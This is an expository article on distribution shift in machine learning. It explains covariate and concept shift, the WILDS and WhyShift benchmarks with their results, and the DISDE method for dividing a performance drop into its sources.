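# Do distribution-shift benchmarks such as WILDS and WhyShift capture the shifts that matter in deployment?

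## Distribution shift and what a benchmark score measures

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data on which the model later runs. It arises, for example, when a hospital installs a different scanner or when a company takes a model fitted to one country's customers into another country. Accuracy usually falls as a result. A distribution-shift benchmark measures this fall in advance. Its makers gather data from several places, periods or groups of people, train models on part of it and test them on a part that differs. The training data come from the source distribution, written P, and the test or deployment data come from the target distribution, written Q.

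In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on 20,000 census records from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The classifier was 10.3 percentage points less accurate on records from Puerto Rico. Testing it on more Californians would not have revealed this drop, and testing it on people from a third place might or might not have. Users of shift benchmarks face the same uncertainty, because a good score on the benchmark's shifts may not predict good results under the shift that occurs in deployment.

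Without further assumptions, good performance on source data does not guarantee good performance on the target. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves this. If some kind of input occurs in the target but never in the source, two possible targets can match on everything else and have opposite outcomes for that input. A learner that sees only source data must produce the same model for both, so the model will be wrong in at least one of them. A benchmark score therefore carries over to deployment only as far as the benchmark's shift resembles the deployment shift, and judging the resemblance requires a way to describe what changed.

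### Which part of the distribution changed

The joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes Y factors into two pieces:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

P(X) is the mix of inputs, for instance the share of people in the data who hold a degree. P(Y|X) is the probability of each outcome for a given input, such as the share of degree-holders who earn more than $50,000. In an X-shift, or covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. In a Y|X-shift, or concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same input has different outcome probabilities in the source and target data.

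An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose the model's only input is whether a person has a degree. In the source, 20% of people have one, and 60% of these graduates have a high income, compared with 10% of everyone else. The most accurate rule predicts a high income for graduates and a low one for everyone else, and it is right 84% of the time (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9). The table shows the results of applying this rule to two targets.

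| | Share of graduates | Graduates with a high income | Accuracy of the source rule | Best accuracy possible from this column |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | 20% | 60% | 84% | 84% |
| Target with more graduates (X-shift) | 60% | 60% | 72% | 72% |
| Target where fewer graduates earn well (shift in Y given X) | 20% | 30% | 78% | 86% |

The X-shift lowers accuracy by 12 points because the target has more graduates, whose incomes are harder to predict. No other rule would do better on that target. The Y|X-shift lowers accuracy by only 6 points, but predicting a low income for everybody would be right 86% of the time, 8 points more than the model. This gap between the model and the best model for the target is the model's regret. Someone who looked only at the drop in accuracy would worry more about the X-shift, where changing the model would not help.

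Label shift is a change in how common the outcomes are. In the strict sense, the inputs that go with each outcome stay the same, which is a natural assumption where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have influenza, and 80% of those with influenza and 10% of those without it have a fever. Then 47% of the feverish patients have influenza. If an epidemic raises the share with influenza to 30% and the two fever rates stay the same, 77% of the feverish patients have it. A strict label shift therefore changes both P(X) and P(Y|X), so an analyst who divides shifts into those two kinds of change will find some of each. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, use the term more loosely for any change in P(Y), and admit that this stretches it.

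Gardner and colleagues add that in almost all real cases the changes are mixed in unknown proportions. This makes it hard to choose a repair, because different changes need different ones. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. It was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. Maryland may have more of the kinds of people for whom the model already predicted poorly in West Virginia, in which case reweighting the West Virginia records may help. It may have kinds of people who are rare in West Virginia, in which case the developers need to survey those groups. Or people with identical records may have different chances of having a job in the two states, in which case the developers need a large new sample from Maryland or more variables. Cai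 and colleagues propose a method, DISDE, that divides a performance drop among these explanations. It isolates the Y|X part by comparing the model's losses in the two states over inputs that are common in both. Liu and colleagues applied DISDE to the Californian classifier and attributed 89% of its performance drop in Puerto Rico to a Y|X-shift.

### How a missing variable changes the relation

Why would the same census record mean something different in Puerto Rico? A common reason is that something relevant is not in the record. Call it Z. What a model can learn from X alone is then an average over Z, which *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* expresses as an expectation and which for a Z with a few possible values is a sum:

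P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X, Z = z) · P(Z = z|X), summed over the values z

Every P(Y|X, Z) may be identical in source and target. If the mix of Z differs, the average moves anyway.

In the example of the invented graduates, Z could be fluency in English. If 65% of fluent graduates and 15% of the others have a high income in both places, then 60% of graduates have a high income where 90% are fluent, but only 30% do where 30% are fluent. This is exactly the Y|X-shift in the table, although the chance of a high income given education and fluency is the same in both places. A model trained on source data that includes fluency would predict high incomes only for fluent graduates, and it would be right about 88% of the time in the target without any target data.

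The real case was similar. Liu and colleagues found the largest Y|X differences among college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. They guessed that language was the reason and added a column on English proficiency from the Census Bureau's survey. This reduced the loss in Puerto Rico from 10.3 points to 2.1. In South Dakota, where the Californian classifier had lost almost as much (9.9 points), the same column brought no significant improvement. Liu and colleagues call their case study a heuristic vignette, and it covers only two targets. Still, the two nearly equal drops had different causes, which could not have been inferred from the scores alone.

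The type of a shift therefore depends partly on which variables we include as inputs. For example, if we include English proficiency, much of the difference between California and Puerto Rico counts as an X-shift.

The hidden variable often influences both the inputs and the outcome. A change in it can then shift P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X) at once, as Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Shift Happens*. In their simulation, the outcome rises with the input within every environment, but a regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope, an instance of Simpson's paradox. Several training methods designed for robustness also got the direction wrong.

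Tabular data is prone to changes in P(Y|X) because the columns can leave out variables that affect the label. *Modeling and Exploiting Data Heterogeneity under Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a one-bedroom flat, which rents for $3,075 on average in Manhattan and $1,050 in Pittsburgh. A model with no column for location cannot distinguish the two. People label photographs by looking at them, so nearly everything that determines the label is in the pixels, and P(Y|X) should stay the same unless the labelling is careless. This reasoning depends on how the labels are made, and it is weaker for images whose labels come from another source, such as a satellite picture paired with a survey of household wealth.

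### How benchmarks split their domains

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2021), a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts, treats the data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, cameras, regions or users. Each domain has its own distribution, and the training and test sets weight the domains differently.

In domain generalization, the test data come from domains that don't appear in training. For example, a tumour detector may be trained on tissue slides from some hospitals and tested on slides from another. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also appears in training, but in a different proportion, and the aim is to do well on each domain, including the rare ones. One WILDS task, for instance, is to recognise toxic comments equally well whichever demographic group they mention. Some datasets combine both kinds of shift. In FMoW, the test satellite images are from later years than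 the training images but cover the same regions of the world.

These terms specify which domains appear on each side of the split, but not whether P(X) or P(Y|X) changed. A new hospital may stain its slides differently without changing which tissue counts as a tumour, which is an X-shift. It may also serve patients whose unrecorded habits change their risk, so that the same medical record implies a different risk than before, which is a Y|X-shift. Subpopulation shift can also be of either kind. Suppose a training set mixes Californian and Puerto Rican records nine to one and deployment reverses the ratio. Both domains appear in training, but if the records have no column for territory, territory is a missing variable and the new ratio changes P(Y|X).

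### Training methods and their scores

The usual way to train a model is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which pools the source data and chooses the model with the lowest average loss, where loss is a numerical penalty for wrong predictions. ERM uses no information about the target distribution.

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces the average with a worst case. The developer picks a set U of distributions, the ambiguity set, and solves

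min over f of max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

The chosen model f is the one whose highest expected loss ℓ across the distributions in the set is smallest. The set may hold every distribution within some distance of the source, which in practice means reweighting the training examples or perturbing them slightly. In group DRO, it consists of the groups present in training. If the set is too narrow, the real target lies outside it, and if it is too wide, the model loses accuracy because it is trained for cases that never occur. Zhao notes that group DRO cannot protect a group that is absent from the training data.

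Invariance methods use several training domains to find features whose relation to the outcome is the same in all of them. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), for example, looks for a representation of the input on which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. In a common example, the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that relies on the background does well on these photographs but misclassifies a cow on a beach. The correlation between background and animal is spurious, meaning that it helps prediction in the source but weakens or reverses in some targets. An invariance method can identify the animal's shape as the stable feature if the training domains differ in how often cows stand on grass. Otherwise, the background looks just as stable as the shape, and the method cannot separate the two.

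Benchmarks score all of these methods in much the same way. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on held-out data from the source, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data from the target. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the group where the model does worst, and it can be far below the model's accuracy on other groups. In Koh and colleagues' FMoW example, a model correctly identifies the use of land or buildings in 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa.

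### Synthetic and natural shifts

Many shift datasets contain changes that researchers made on purpose. The best documented is Colored MNIST, in which the colour of handwritten digits is correlated with their label. In the version that *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) analyses, this correlation is +90% in one domain, +80% in another and −90% in a third, so a model that trains on the first two and relies on colour fails catastrophically on the third. ImageNet-C adds noise and other corruptions to photographs, and Waterbirds swaps the backgrounds behind birds. Researchers know what changed in these synthetic shifts, but success on them does not necessarily transfer to other shifts. Koh and colleagues cite models that withstand corrupted images but not a change of dataset, and a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset but consistently reduced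 it on satellite images. Natural shifts, such as those between hospitals, states or years, are closer to what deployed models encounter, but the data do not come with a record of which part of the distribution changed.

Researchers disagree about what to do with this trade-off. Koh and colleagues would work with domain experts to collect realistic natural shifts that lower accuracy, drawn from many applications. On this view, a method that succeeds across the collection deserves some trust in other applications. Liu and colleagues, who built WhyShift, reply that benchmarks of natural shifts also need to identify the type of each shift, because findings that hold under X-shifts can fail under Y|X-shifts. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) that most popular benchmarks leave out the shifts under which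 shortcuts do harm, so a model that depends on shortcuts can still score well. Their coauthor Sanmi Koyejo describes such a shortcut in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). A model trained to spot collapsed lungs in medical images had learned to rely on the chest tubes that doctors insert after diagnosis. It could miss untreated patients, and a test set full of images with chest tubes would not have exposed the problem.

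## WILDS and the case for collecting natural shifts

Koh and colleagues built WILDS because success on synthetic shifts does not necessarily carry over to natural ones. They meant it to complement synthetic tests, which they consider useful for controlled experiments, with shifts that come from the applications themselves.

WILDS judges a benchmark's realism by three components, each of which can fail separately. The data should be what a real application could collect. The task and the score should measure success in that application. The split should produce training and test sets that could arise in deployment. If a pedestrian detector is trained only on daytime photos and tested at night, the photos and the task are realistic, but the split is not, because any reasonable training set would include nighttime photos.

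The second component puts Koh and colleagues at odds with much research on tabular data. Their example of a "toy" problem without a real-world application is predicting whether a person in a popular census dataset earns more than $50,000. Liu and colleagues used the same kind of task to study the shift from California to Puerto Rico.

### Selection criteria and the ten datasets

Koh and colleagues worked with experts in each field to look for datasets that met three criteria. The first is a large drop in performance between ID and OOD data. The second is real-world relevance, in the sense just described. The third, which they call potential leverage, is that the training data must contain something a method could use to learn robustness, because no model can generalize to arbitrary shifts. In practice, this means having several training domains, with each example labeled with its domain.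 For instance, the training photos in the wildlife dataset iWildCam come from 243 cameras, so a method could learn to separate the animals from their surroundings.

| Dataset | Input | Outcome to predict | Domains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iWildCam | Photo from a motion-triggered camera | Animal species | 323 cameras |
| Camelyon17 | Patch of a lymph-node slide | Tumour or no tumour | 5 hospitals |
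| RxRx1 | Microscope image of cells | Which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells received | 51 experimental batches |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Structure of a molecule | Results of 128 laboratory tests | 120,084 groups of structurally similar molecules |
| GlobalWheat | Overhead photo of a wheat field | Position of each wheat head | 47 imaging sessions |
| CivilComments | Online comment | Toxic or not | 8 demographic identities that comments mention |
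| FMoW | Satellite image | One of 62 types of building or land use | 16 years and 5 world regions |
| PovertyMap | Satellite image | Household wealth according to surveys | 23 countries, urban and rural |
| Amazon | Product review | Star rating | Reviewers |
| Py150 | Python code | Next token | 8,421 code repositories |

### Camelyon17: a new hospital

Five Dutch hospitals each supplied ten slides of lymph-node tissue, on which pathologists had marked the spread of breast cancer. Koh and colleagues cut these slides into about 450,000 patches of 96 by 96 pixels. The task is to predict whether the centre of a patch contains any tumour. The training set has 302,436 patches from three hospitals. A fourth hospital supplies the validation data, which researchers use to choose a model's settings, and the fifth supplies 85,054 test patches. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain their tissue,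 so similar tissue can differ in colour between hospitals.

Koh and colleagues trained a standard image network from scratch with ERM. It correctly classified 93.2% of held-out patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% from the fourth hospital and 70.3% from the fifth. Half of the patches contain tumour, so guessing would give 50%. Accuracy at the fifth hospital also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points over ten training runs that differed only in their random seed.

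The headline drop of 23 points depends on several choices. Koh and colleagues tested on the fifth hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive. When they chose the model's settings using patches from the training hospitals instead of the fourth hospital, the scores became 98.7% and 65.8%, a drop of 33 points. The dataset also has few domains to generalize from. According to *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), three of the five hospitals used the same type of scanner and the other two each used a different one. The split is realistic, since developers train on a few hospitals and sell to others, but the task is simpler than clinical work. On whole slides, tumour and normal tissue are usually far from balanced, and evaluations often score the slide as a whole.

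### FMoW: later years and different regions

FMoW combines a shift in time with a shift in region. The model trains on 76,863 satellite images taken before 2013 and is tested on 22,108 images from 2016 onwards. The score is the model's accuracy in the worst of five regions. Average accuracy falls from 59.7% on images from the training years to 53.0% on the later ones, but worst-region accuracy falls from 58.3% to 32.3%.

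On the later images, the model was least accurate in Africa. On images from the training years, it was right 69.1% of the time there, more often than in Asia, Europe or the Americas. The large regional gap appears only when the shifts in region and year occur together, so a benchmark that tested the regions without the change of years would not have shown it.

Koh and colleagues investigated the cause but did not determine it. A label shift may contribute, because the African images show fewer recreational facilities and more single homes than images from elsewhere. A shortage of training images cannot fully explain the result, because Oceania also has few and accuracy was still highest there. A new satellite sensor came into use in 2014, but accuracy declined gradually rather than falling sharply when it was introduced.

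### How much of a drop comes from the shift

A model can score lower on the target simply because the target is harder. Wheat heads, for example, are more difficult to tell apart where the crop grows densely. A detector trained on European fields may do worse in a densely planted region, but so may a detector trained in that region. Write A(P→Q) for the accuracy of a model that trains on P and is tested on Q. The raw drop then has two parts:

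A(P→P) − A(P→Q) = [A(P→P) − A(Q→Q)] + [A(Q→Q) − A(P→Q)]

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty between source and target. The second is the accuracy lost by training on the source instead of the target, which is close to regret.

To isolate the second bracket, we need a model trained on the target. Koh and colleagues call this comparison test-to-test. It is fair only with as much labelled data from the target as from the source, and none of the ten datasets has that much. Koh and colleagues usually use mixed-to-test instead, where the model trains on a mixture of source and target data and is tested on the target. This may understate the best ID performance, because the model has to fit both distributions at once.

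Where the target data are too scarce even for that, Koh and colleagues use three comparisons that do not control for difficulty. The train-to-train comparison measures the raw drop from the model's score on held-out source data to its score on the target data. This is reasonable for iWildCam and Py150 because they divided the many cameras and repositories at random, so neither the source nor the target should be harder. The average comparison measures the gap between accuracy on the worst group and overall accuracy. The random-split comparison shuffles all the data before dividing them, and they use it for OGB-MolPCBA to match earlier work.

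In FMoW, the estimated effect of the shift depends considerably on the baseline. The raw drop in worst-region accuracy is 26.0 points. A model also trained on later images reached 48.6% in its worst region, compared with 32.3% for the ordinary model. The shift therefore accounts for about 16 points of the drop, and the other 10 may reflect harder images. On Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the shift caused at least half of the raw drop.

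The next table gives the results for ERM on all ten datasets.

| Dataset | Score | ID baseline | ID | OOD | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iWildCam | Macro F1 (counts rare and common species equally) | Train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Accuracy | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| RxRx1 | Accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Average precision | Random split | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |
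| GlobalWheat | Accuracy, averaged over sessions | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| CivilComments | Worst-group accuracy | Average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| FMoW | Worst-region accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| PovertyMap | Correlation with surveyed wealth, urban or rural, whichever is lower | Mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Amazon | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | Average | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |
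| Py150 | Accuracy on method and class names | Train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |

Every dataset shows a gap, and three training methods designed for robustness left most of these gaps in place. But the rows are not comparable with one another, and those with an average baseline need the most care. Even if the model is equally good for everyone, its accuracy will be below average for some reviewers by chance. Koh and colleagues calculated this effect for a similar dataset of Yelp reviews, with 25 reviews per reviewer. Average accuracy was 71.5%, and accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile was 56.0%, but chance alone would have produced a 10th-percentile accuracy of 60.1%. Chance therefore accounted for more than two thirds of the gap. It must also explain some of the Amazon gap.

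The CivilComments gap can be large even if the model is equally accurate across identities. The OOD figure is the model's lowest accuracy on any group, where a group is either the toxic or the harmless comments that mention one identity. Toxic comments are much rarer than harmless ones, so a model may miss many of them, whichever identity they mention, and still have a high average accuracy.

### The shifts that WILDS leaves out

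WILDS only includes datasets with a large drop in performance, so its table can't be used to estimate how often natural shifts do harm. Koh and colleagues are open about this selection, and it suits their purpose. They built WILDS to develop better training methods, and if a shift doesn't reduce accuracy, there is no drop for a method to fix. They also published results on five data sources that they rejected, either entirely or for particular shifts.

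Changes in time of day and location made little difference when models had to detect whether cars, pedestrians, traffic lights and other objects appeared in driving photos from the BDD100K collection. A model trained on a mixture of day and night photos scored 87.1% on similar photos and 89.7% on non-daytime photos. A model trained on photos from New York scored 87.9% on New York photos and 86.9% on California photos. Earlier studies found larger drops on the same collection when the model had to draw a box around each object or outline it, so the size of the drop depends on the task as well as the shift.

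The passage of time had little effect on accuracy for reviews. On Amazon reviews written between 2014 and 2018, a model trained on reviews up to 2013 was at most 1.1 points less accurate than a model trained on the later period. On Yelp, the largest difference was about 3 points. Changes of product category had uneven effects. A model trained on reviews of books, films, kitchenware and electronics was 7.8 points less accurate on clothing reviews than a model trained on clothing reviews, but lost little or no accuracy in many other categories.

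The fourth source was a record of New York police stops of pedestrians suspected of carrying a weapon. Koh and colleagues oppose the policy behind these stops as racially discriminatory, and used the data only as an example of what happens in real policing. Their model predicted from the officer's form whether the person had a weapon. At a threshold that found 60% of all weapons, 36% of the white pedestrians it flagged had one, compared with 13.5% of the Black pedestrians. Training only on stops of Black pedestrians did not raise the second figure, which was then 13.1%, so the disparity does not seem to be a subpopulation shift, although it resembles one. It lies in the first bracket of the equation above. The data are noisier for some groups, possibly because of how the police chose whom to stop, and better training on the same columns would not remove the difference.

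The fifth, ENCODE, did show a drop. The task is to predict where a regulatory protein binds to DNA in a cell type absent from training. For the protein JUND, average precision, which measures how well a model ranks true binding sites above other sites, fell from 54.1 to 42.9 when Koh and colleagues tested on new cell types. For another protein, MAX, the difference was not significant.

Koh and colleagues rejected ENCODE partly because training was unstable and partly because one model could not fit all the cell types, even when trained on data from each. Models for JUND that were trained and tested on a single cell type averaged 62.4, compared with 54.1 for models trained and tested on a mixture. The researchers suspect that the model was too small or that the inputs lacked something relevant. If the inputs were the problem, ENCODE would resemble the census records that omitted English proficiency.

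Koh and colleagues left out of WILDS the shifts that a model's own output causes, as when fraudsters adapt to a fraud detector. Other shifts are hard to include because the data isn't public. Privacy law keeps many medical records out of public benchmarks, and the developers of commercial speech recognition systems have not released their training data.

### Shifts that one model can fit

ENCODE points to a second effect of the selection. Koh and colleagues use the mixed-to-test comparison as a sanity check as well as a baseline. If a model trained on both source and target data does well on both, then such a model exists, and a better training method might find it without target data. FMoW passes this check because adding later images to the training set, without enlarging it, raised average accuracy on later images from 53.0% to 57.4% and lowered it on earlier ones only from 59.7% to 59.0%.

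They reason that if no such model can be found, the shift may be intractable for that kind of model, and no training method would do well on the benchmark. They make a similar point about medicine, where the relation between a patient's record and the outcome can change abruptly when doctors alter a procedure. Past data may contain nothing that a model could use to learn to handle such a change.

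This rule is sensible for comparing training methods, but it favours shifts that one robust model can solve over shifts that require new data, additional variables or a separate model for each place. Deployed systems can face either kind. Koh and colleagues report the mixed-to-test comparison for only five of the ten datasets, so the rule is not a strict filter and WILDS may still contain some changes in P(Y|X).

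A shift may still be solvable even if no single model can handle it. In *Chaos Is a LADDER*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider domains that each have their own rule for mapping an input's content to its label. For a simplified linear case, they prove that one predictor fitted to the pooled data has an average excess loss above a positive bound. This bound grows with the variance of the rule across domains, and more data would not remove the loss.

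The LADDER method trains a separate classifier for each source domain. For a new domain, it compares the general style of the images with that of each source and gives the most weight to classifiers from similar sources. For images from a camera in a cloudy forest, it would rely mainly on classifiers trained on other forests. The method needs a set of unlabeled images from the new domain, and it assumes that domains with a similar style have similar classification rules.

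Jiang and colleagues report higher accuracy on FMoW and on a version of iWildCam grouped by location. The gains suggest that domain-specific rules may help even on datasets selected for WILDS.

### Scores since 2021

The scores in the table date from 2021, but networks trained the same way on Camelyon17 still lose accuracy at new hospitals. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) trained a network of the same design, also from scratch, that was 96.6% accurate on data from the training hospitals but 78.7% and 67.3% accurate at the two held-out hospitals. The 11-point difference between those two also shows that accuracy at one new hospital can be a poor predictor of accuracy at another.

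Most of the failure seems to come from colour. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) reports AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random tumour patch above a random normal one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Another standard image network, ResNet-18, trained from scratch, had an AUC of 0.998 on the training hospitals and 0.754 at a held-out hospital. Stain normalisation, which redraws every image with the same standard dyes, raised the held-out AUC to 0.984. The standard came from a single training patch, so the correction used no statistics from the new hospital. Simply standardising the colour channels of each image worked as well (0.987), whereas a fixed random change of colours widened the gap (0.631).

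Pretraining also helps greatly. In *PRISM*, Koyun (2026) tested eight large pretrained models, most of them trained on pathology slides. For each of the 20 ordered pairs of hospitals, Koyun fitted a simple classifier to each model's features at the first hospital and tested it at the second. The mean AUC at the new hospital ranged from 0.885 for CLIP, a general image model, to 0.996 for Virchow2, a pathology model. Each classifier learned from one hospital's labels, whereas the WILDS split provides labels from three.

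Koyun used different splits from WILDS and did not report accuracy, so these figures cannot replace the 70.3% in the table. A model can also rank patches almost perfectly and still misclassify many if its cut-off is wrong for the new hospital. Even so, the best pathology models have nearly closed the gap in ranking.

The official WILDS comparison would not show this progress. Koh and colleagues keep one Camelyon17 leaderboard for general training methods, which bars pretrained models and techniques aimed at colour, and a second that allows both. The first leaderboard isolates the contribution of the training method, but it is a poor guide to what a hospital should expect from current software, whose developers can use everything the rules exclude. Koh and colleagues knew in 2021 that specialised colour methods could close the gap on a closely related dataset, and they chose Camelyon17 as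 a controlled test of whether general methods could do the same.

The recovery on Camelyon17 does not show that the other nine gaps have closed. Pathologists knew that staining varied between hospitals and had tools to correct it, but no one has established a similar cause for the fall in accuracy on recent African images in FMoW. Jiang and colleagues still found room for improvement on FMoW and iWildCam in 2026, although they used unlabelled target images and, for iWildCam, their own grouping of the data.

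## WhyShift and the case for naming the type of shift

A WILDS score measures how well a model performs after a shift but doesn't identify what changed. Liu and colleagues argue that a benchmark should do so, because the remedy depends on what changed. For the shifts in WhyShift, they estimate how much of the lost accuracy comes from an X-shift and how much from a Y|X-shift.

Under an X-shift, one model can in principle be the best possible in both the source and the target, because what it has learned about each input stays true. A Y|X-shift can make what the model learned in the source false in the target. In the invented example of the graduates, predicting a high income is the better choice in the source but the worse one in the target, so no rule based on education alone is best in both.

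The census data contain a similar conflict. In the income dataset, 41% of Californians earn more than $50,000, compared with 11% of people in Puerto Rico, although the proportions of men and women and of white and non-white people are much the same. Liu and colleagues tried 22 training methods on Californian records, and none was more than 74% accurate in Puerto Rico. Predicting a low income for everyone would be right 89% of the time there but only 59% of the time in California, so training on Californian records alone gives no basis for choosing that rule.

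Koh and colleagues also recognised that no single model can handle some shifts, but they treated this as a reason against including a dataset in WILDS. Liu and colleagues think such shifts are a large part of what a benchmark should cover. In *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, a talk about this work, co-author Namkoong criticises "one-size-fits-all" benchmarking, in which researchers look for one model that is robust to everything.

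### The datasets and settings

The 2023 version of WhyShift has five datasets. Three come from the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau runs every year. Their tasks are to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether someone aged 18 to 35 lived at the same address a year earlier, and whether a person under 65 with a low income has public health insurance. The other two are about traffic, and their tasks are to predict whether an accident causes a long delay and whether a taxi ride takes more than 30 minutes.

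The domains are mostly states, cities and years. Liu and colleagues chose them because developers often have plenty of data from one place and little from the place where they want to use the model next. Each of the 22 settings has one source domain and between 1 and 50 target domains. The paper examines seven of the settings in detail, with one target for each.

| Task | Source | Target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share of the drop from Y given X | Type of shift |
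| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | Mostly Y given X |
| Same address | Mississippi | Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | Mostly Y given X |
| Taxi ride | New York City | Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | Mostly Y given X |
| Public insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | More Y given X than X |
| Accident delay | California | Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | More Y given X than X |
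| Public insurance | New York, 2010 | New York, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | More X than Y given X |
| Income | Younger Californians | Older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | Mostly X |

The last setting is synthetic. Liu and colleagues wanted a strong X-shift for comparison, so they resampled the Californian records to make the source mostly young people and the target mostly older people. They picked the seven targets to cover a wide range of shifts, so the table does not show how common each type is.

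The 22 methods include logistic regression, neural networks, ensembles of decision trees, five versions of DRO, and methods that rebalance the data or enforce fairness between groups. Liu and colleagues ran each method with up to 200 configurations per pair of source and target, more than 86,000 in all. They selected among the configurations by accuracy on held-out source data. The table shows the drops for XGBoost, a widely used tree ensemble.

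The team later extended the study under a slightly different title, *On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The August 2025 revision covers 8 datasets, 172 source-target pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. The 2023 paper's seven settings already included 169 natural pairs. If the team counted pairs the same way both times, the revision doubled the number of methods but added only three pairs.

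### How DISDE divides a performance drop

The shares in the table come from DISDE, the method of Cai and colleagues. R_P(x) is the model's average loss on input x when outcomes follow the source relation, and R_Q(x) is its average loss on the same input when they follow the target relation. The model's overall loss is E_P[R_P(X)] in the source and E_Q[R_Q(X)] in the target. We would like to isolate a Y|X-shift by replacing R_P with R_Q while holding the mix of inputs fixed.

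But which mix? If some inputs occur only in the target, the source data contain no information about R_P for them. Cai and colleagues therefore make the comparison on a third mix of inputs, the shared distribution S. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of an input in the source and target, its density in S is

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

An input has a high density in S only if it is common in both places, and a density of zero if it is missing from either. The drop then splits into three steps:

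E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] =
(E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) — inputs change from P to S
\+ (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) — Y|X changes on S
\+ (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]) — inputs change from S to Q

The intermediate terms cancel, so the steps always add up to the whole drop. The step from P to S is large if the inputs that both places share are harder than the usual source inputs. The step from S to Q is large if the model does badly on inputs that are common in the target but rare or absent in the source.

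Suppose a lender's model predicts whether applicants will repay, using only their customer type. Most customers of every type repay, so the model predicts repayment for everyone, and its error rate is the share who default. The lender then opens a branch in another city, where half the applicants are businesses, a customer type the first branch never served.

| Customer | Share of source | Share of target | Share of S | Error rate in source | Error rate in target |
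| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Returning | 75% | 25% | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| New | 25% | 25% | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| Business | 0% | 50% | 0% | Unknown | 40% |

For returning customers, pq/(p+q) is 0.75 × 0.25 / 1 = 0.1875. For new customers it is 0.25 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.125, and for businesses it is zero. Dividing each value by their total, 0.3125, gives the shares of 60% for returning customers and 40% for new customers.

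The error rate is 15% in the source (0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 30%) and 35% in the target. For the customers in S, it is 18% with the source's default rates and 28% with the target's. The 20-point drop in accuracy therefore consists of 3 points for the step from P to S, 10 points (half the total) for the change in Y|X, and 7 points for the step from S to Q.

Real records have too many columns for such a table, since few people match on all of them. Cai and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict whether a record comes from the source or the target. Given equal numbers of both, a good classifier would estimate a 25% probability that a returning customer's record comes from the target, 50% for a new customer's and 100% for a business's. They then weight each source record by the probability that it came from the target, and each target record by the probability that it came from the source.

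In the source, the weights of 0.25 and 0.5 turn the 75:25 ratio of returning to new customers into 60:40. In the target, the weights of 0.75, 0.5 and 0 also produce 60:40 and remove the businesses. The analyst then averages the model's losses with these weights, after correcting for any difference in sample size. This requires only enough labelled target data to evaluate a model, usually much less than training requires.

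Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on shifts whose cause they knew. In one test, accuracy fell 8.4 points between West Virginia and Maryland, partly because they had withheld the education column. DISDE attributed 6.3 of those points to a Y|X-shift, with a standard error of about one point. When they restored the column and retrained the model on West Virginia, its accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%.

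Another experiment trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on the general population. DISDE attributed 17.2 points of the accuracy drop to the step from S to Q and almost nothing to the other steps. Adding training data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included all ages but overrepresented young people, reweighting it was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

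In that last case, the step from S to Q (5.2 points) was larger than the step from P to S (2.0 points). A developer who went by the size of these terms would have collected new data, which turned out to be unnecessary. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the two X steps can be somewhat arbitrary. The division between X and Y|X is more dependable.

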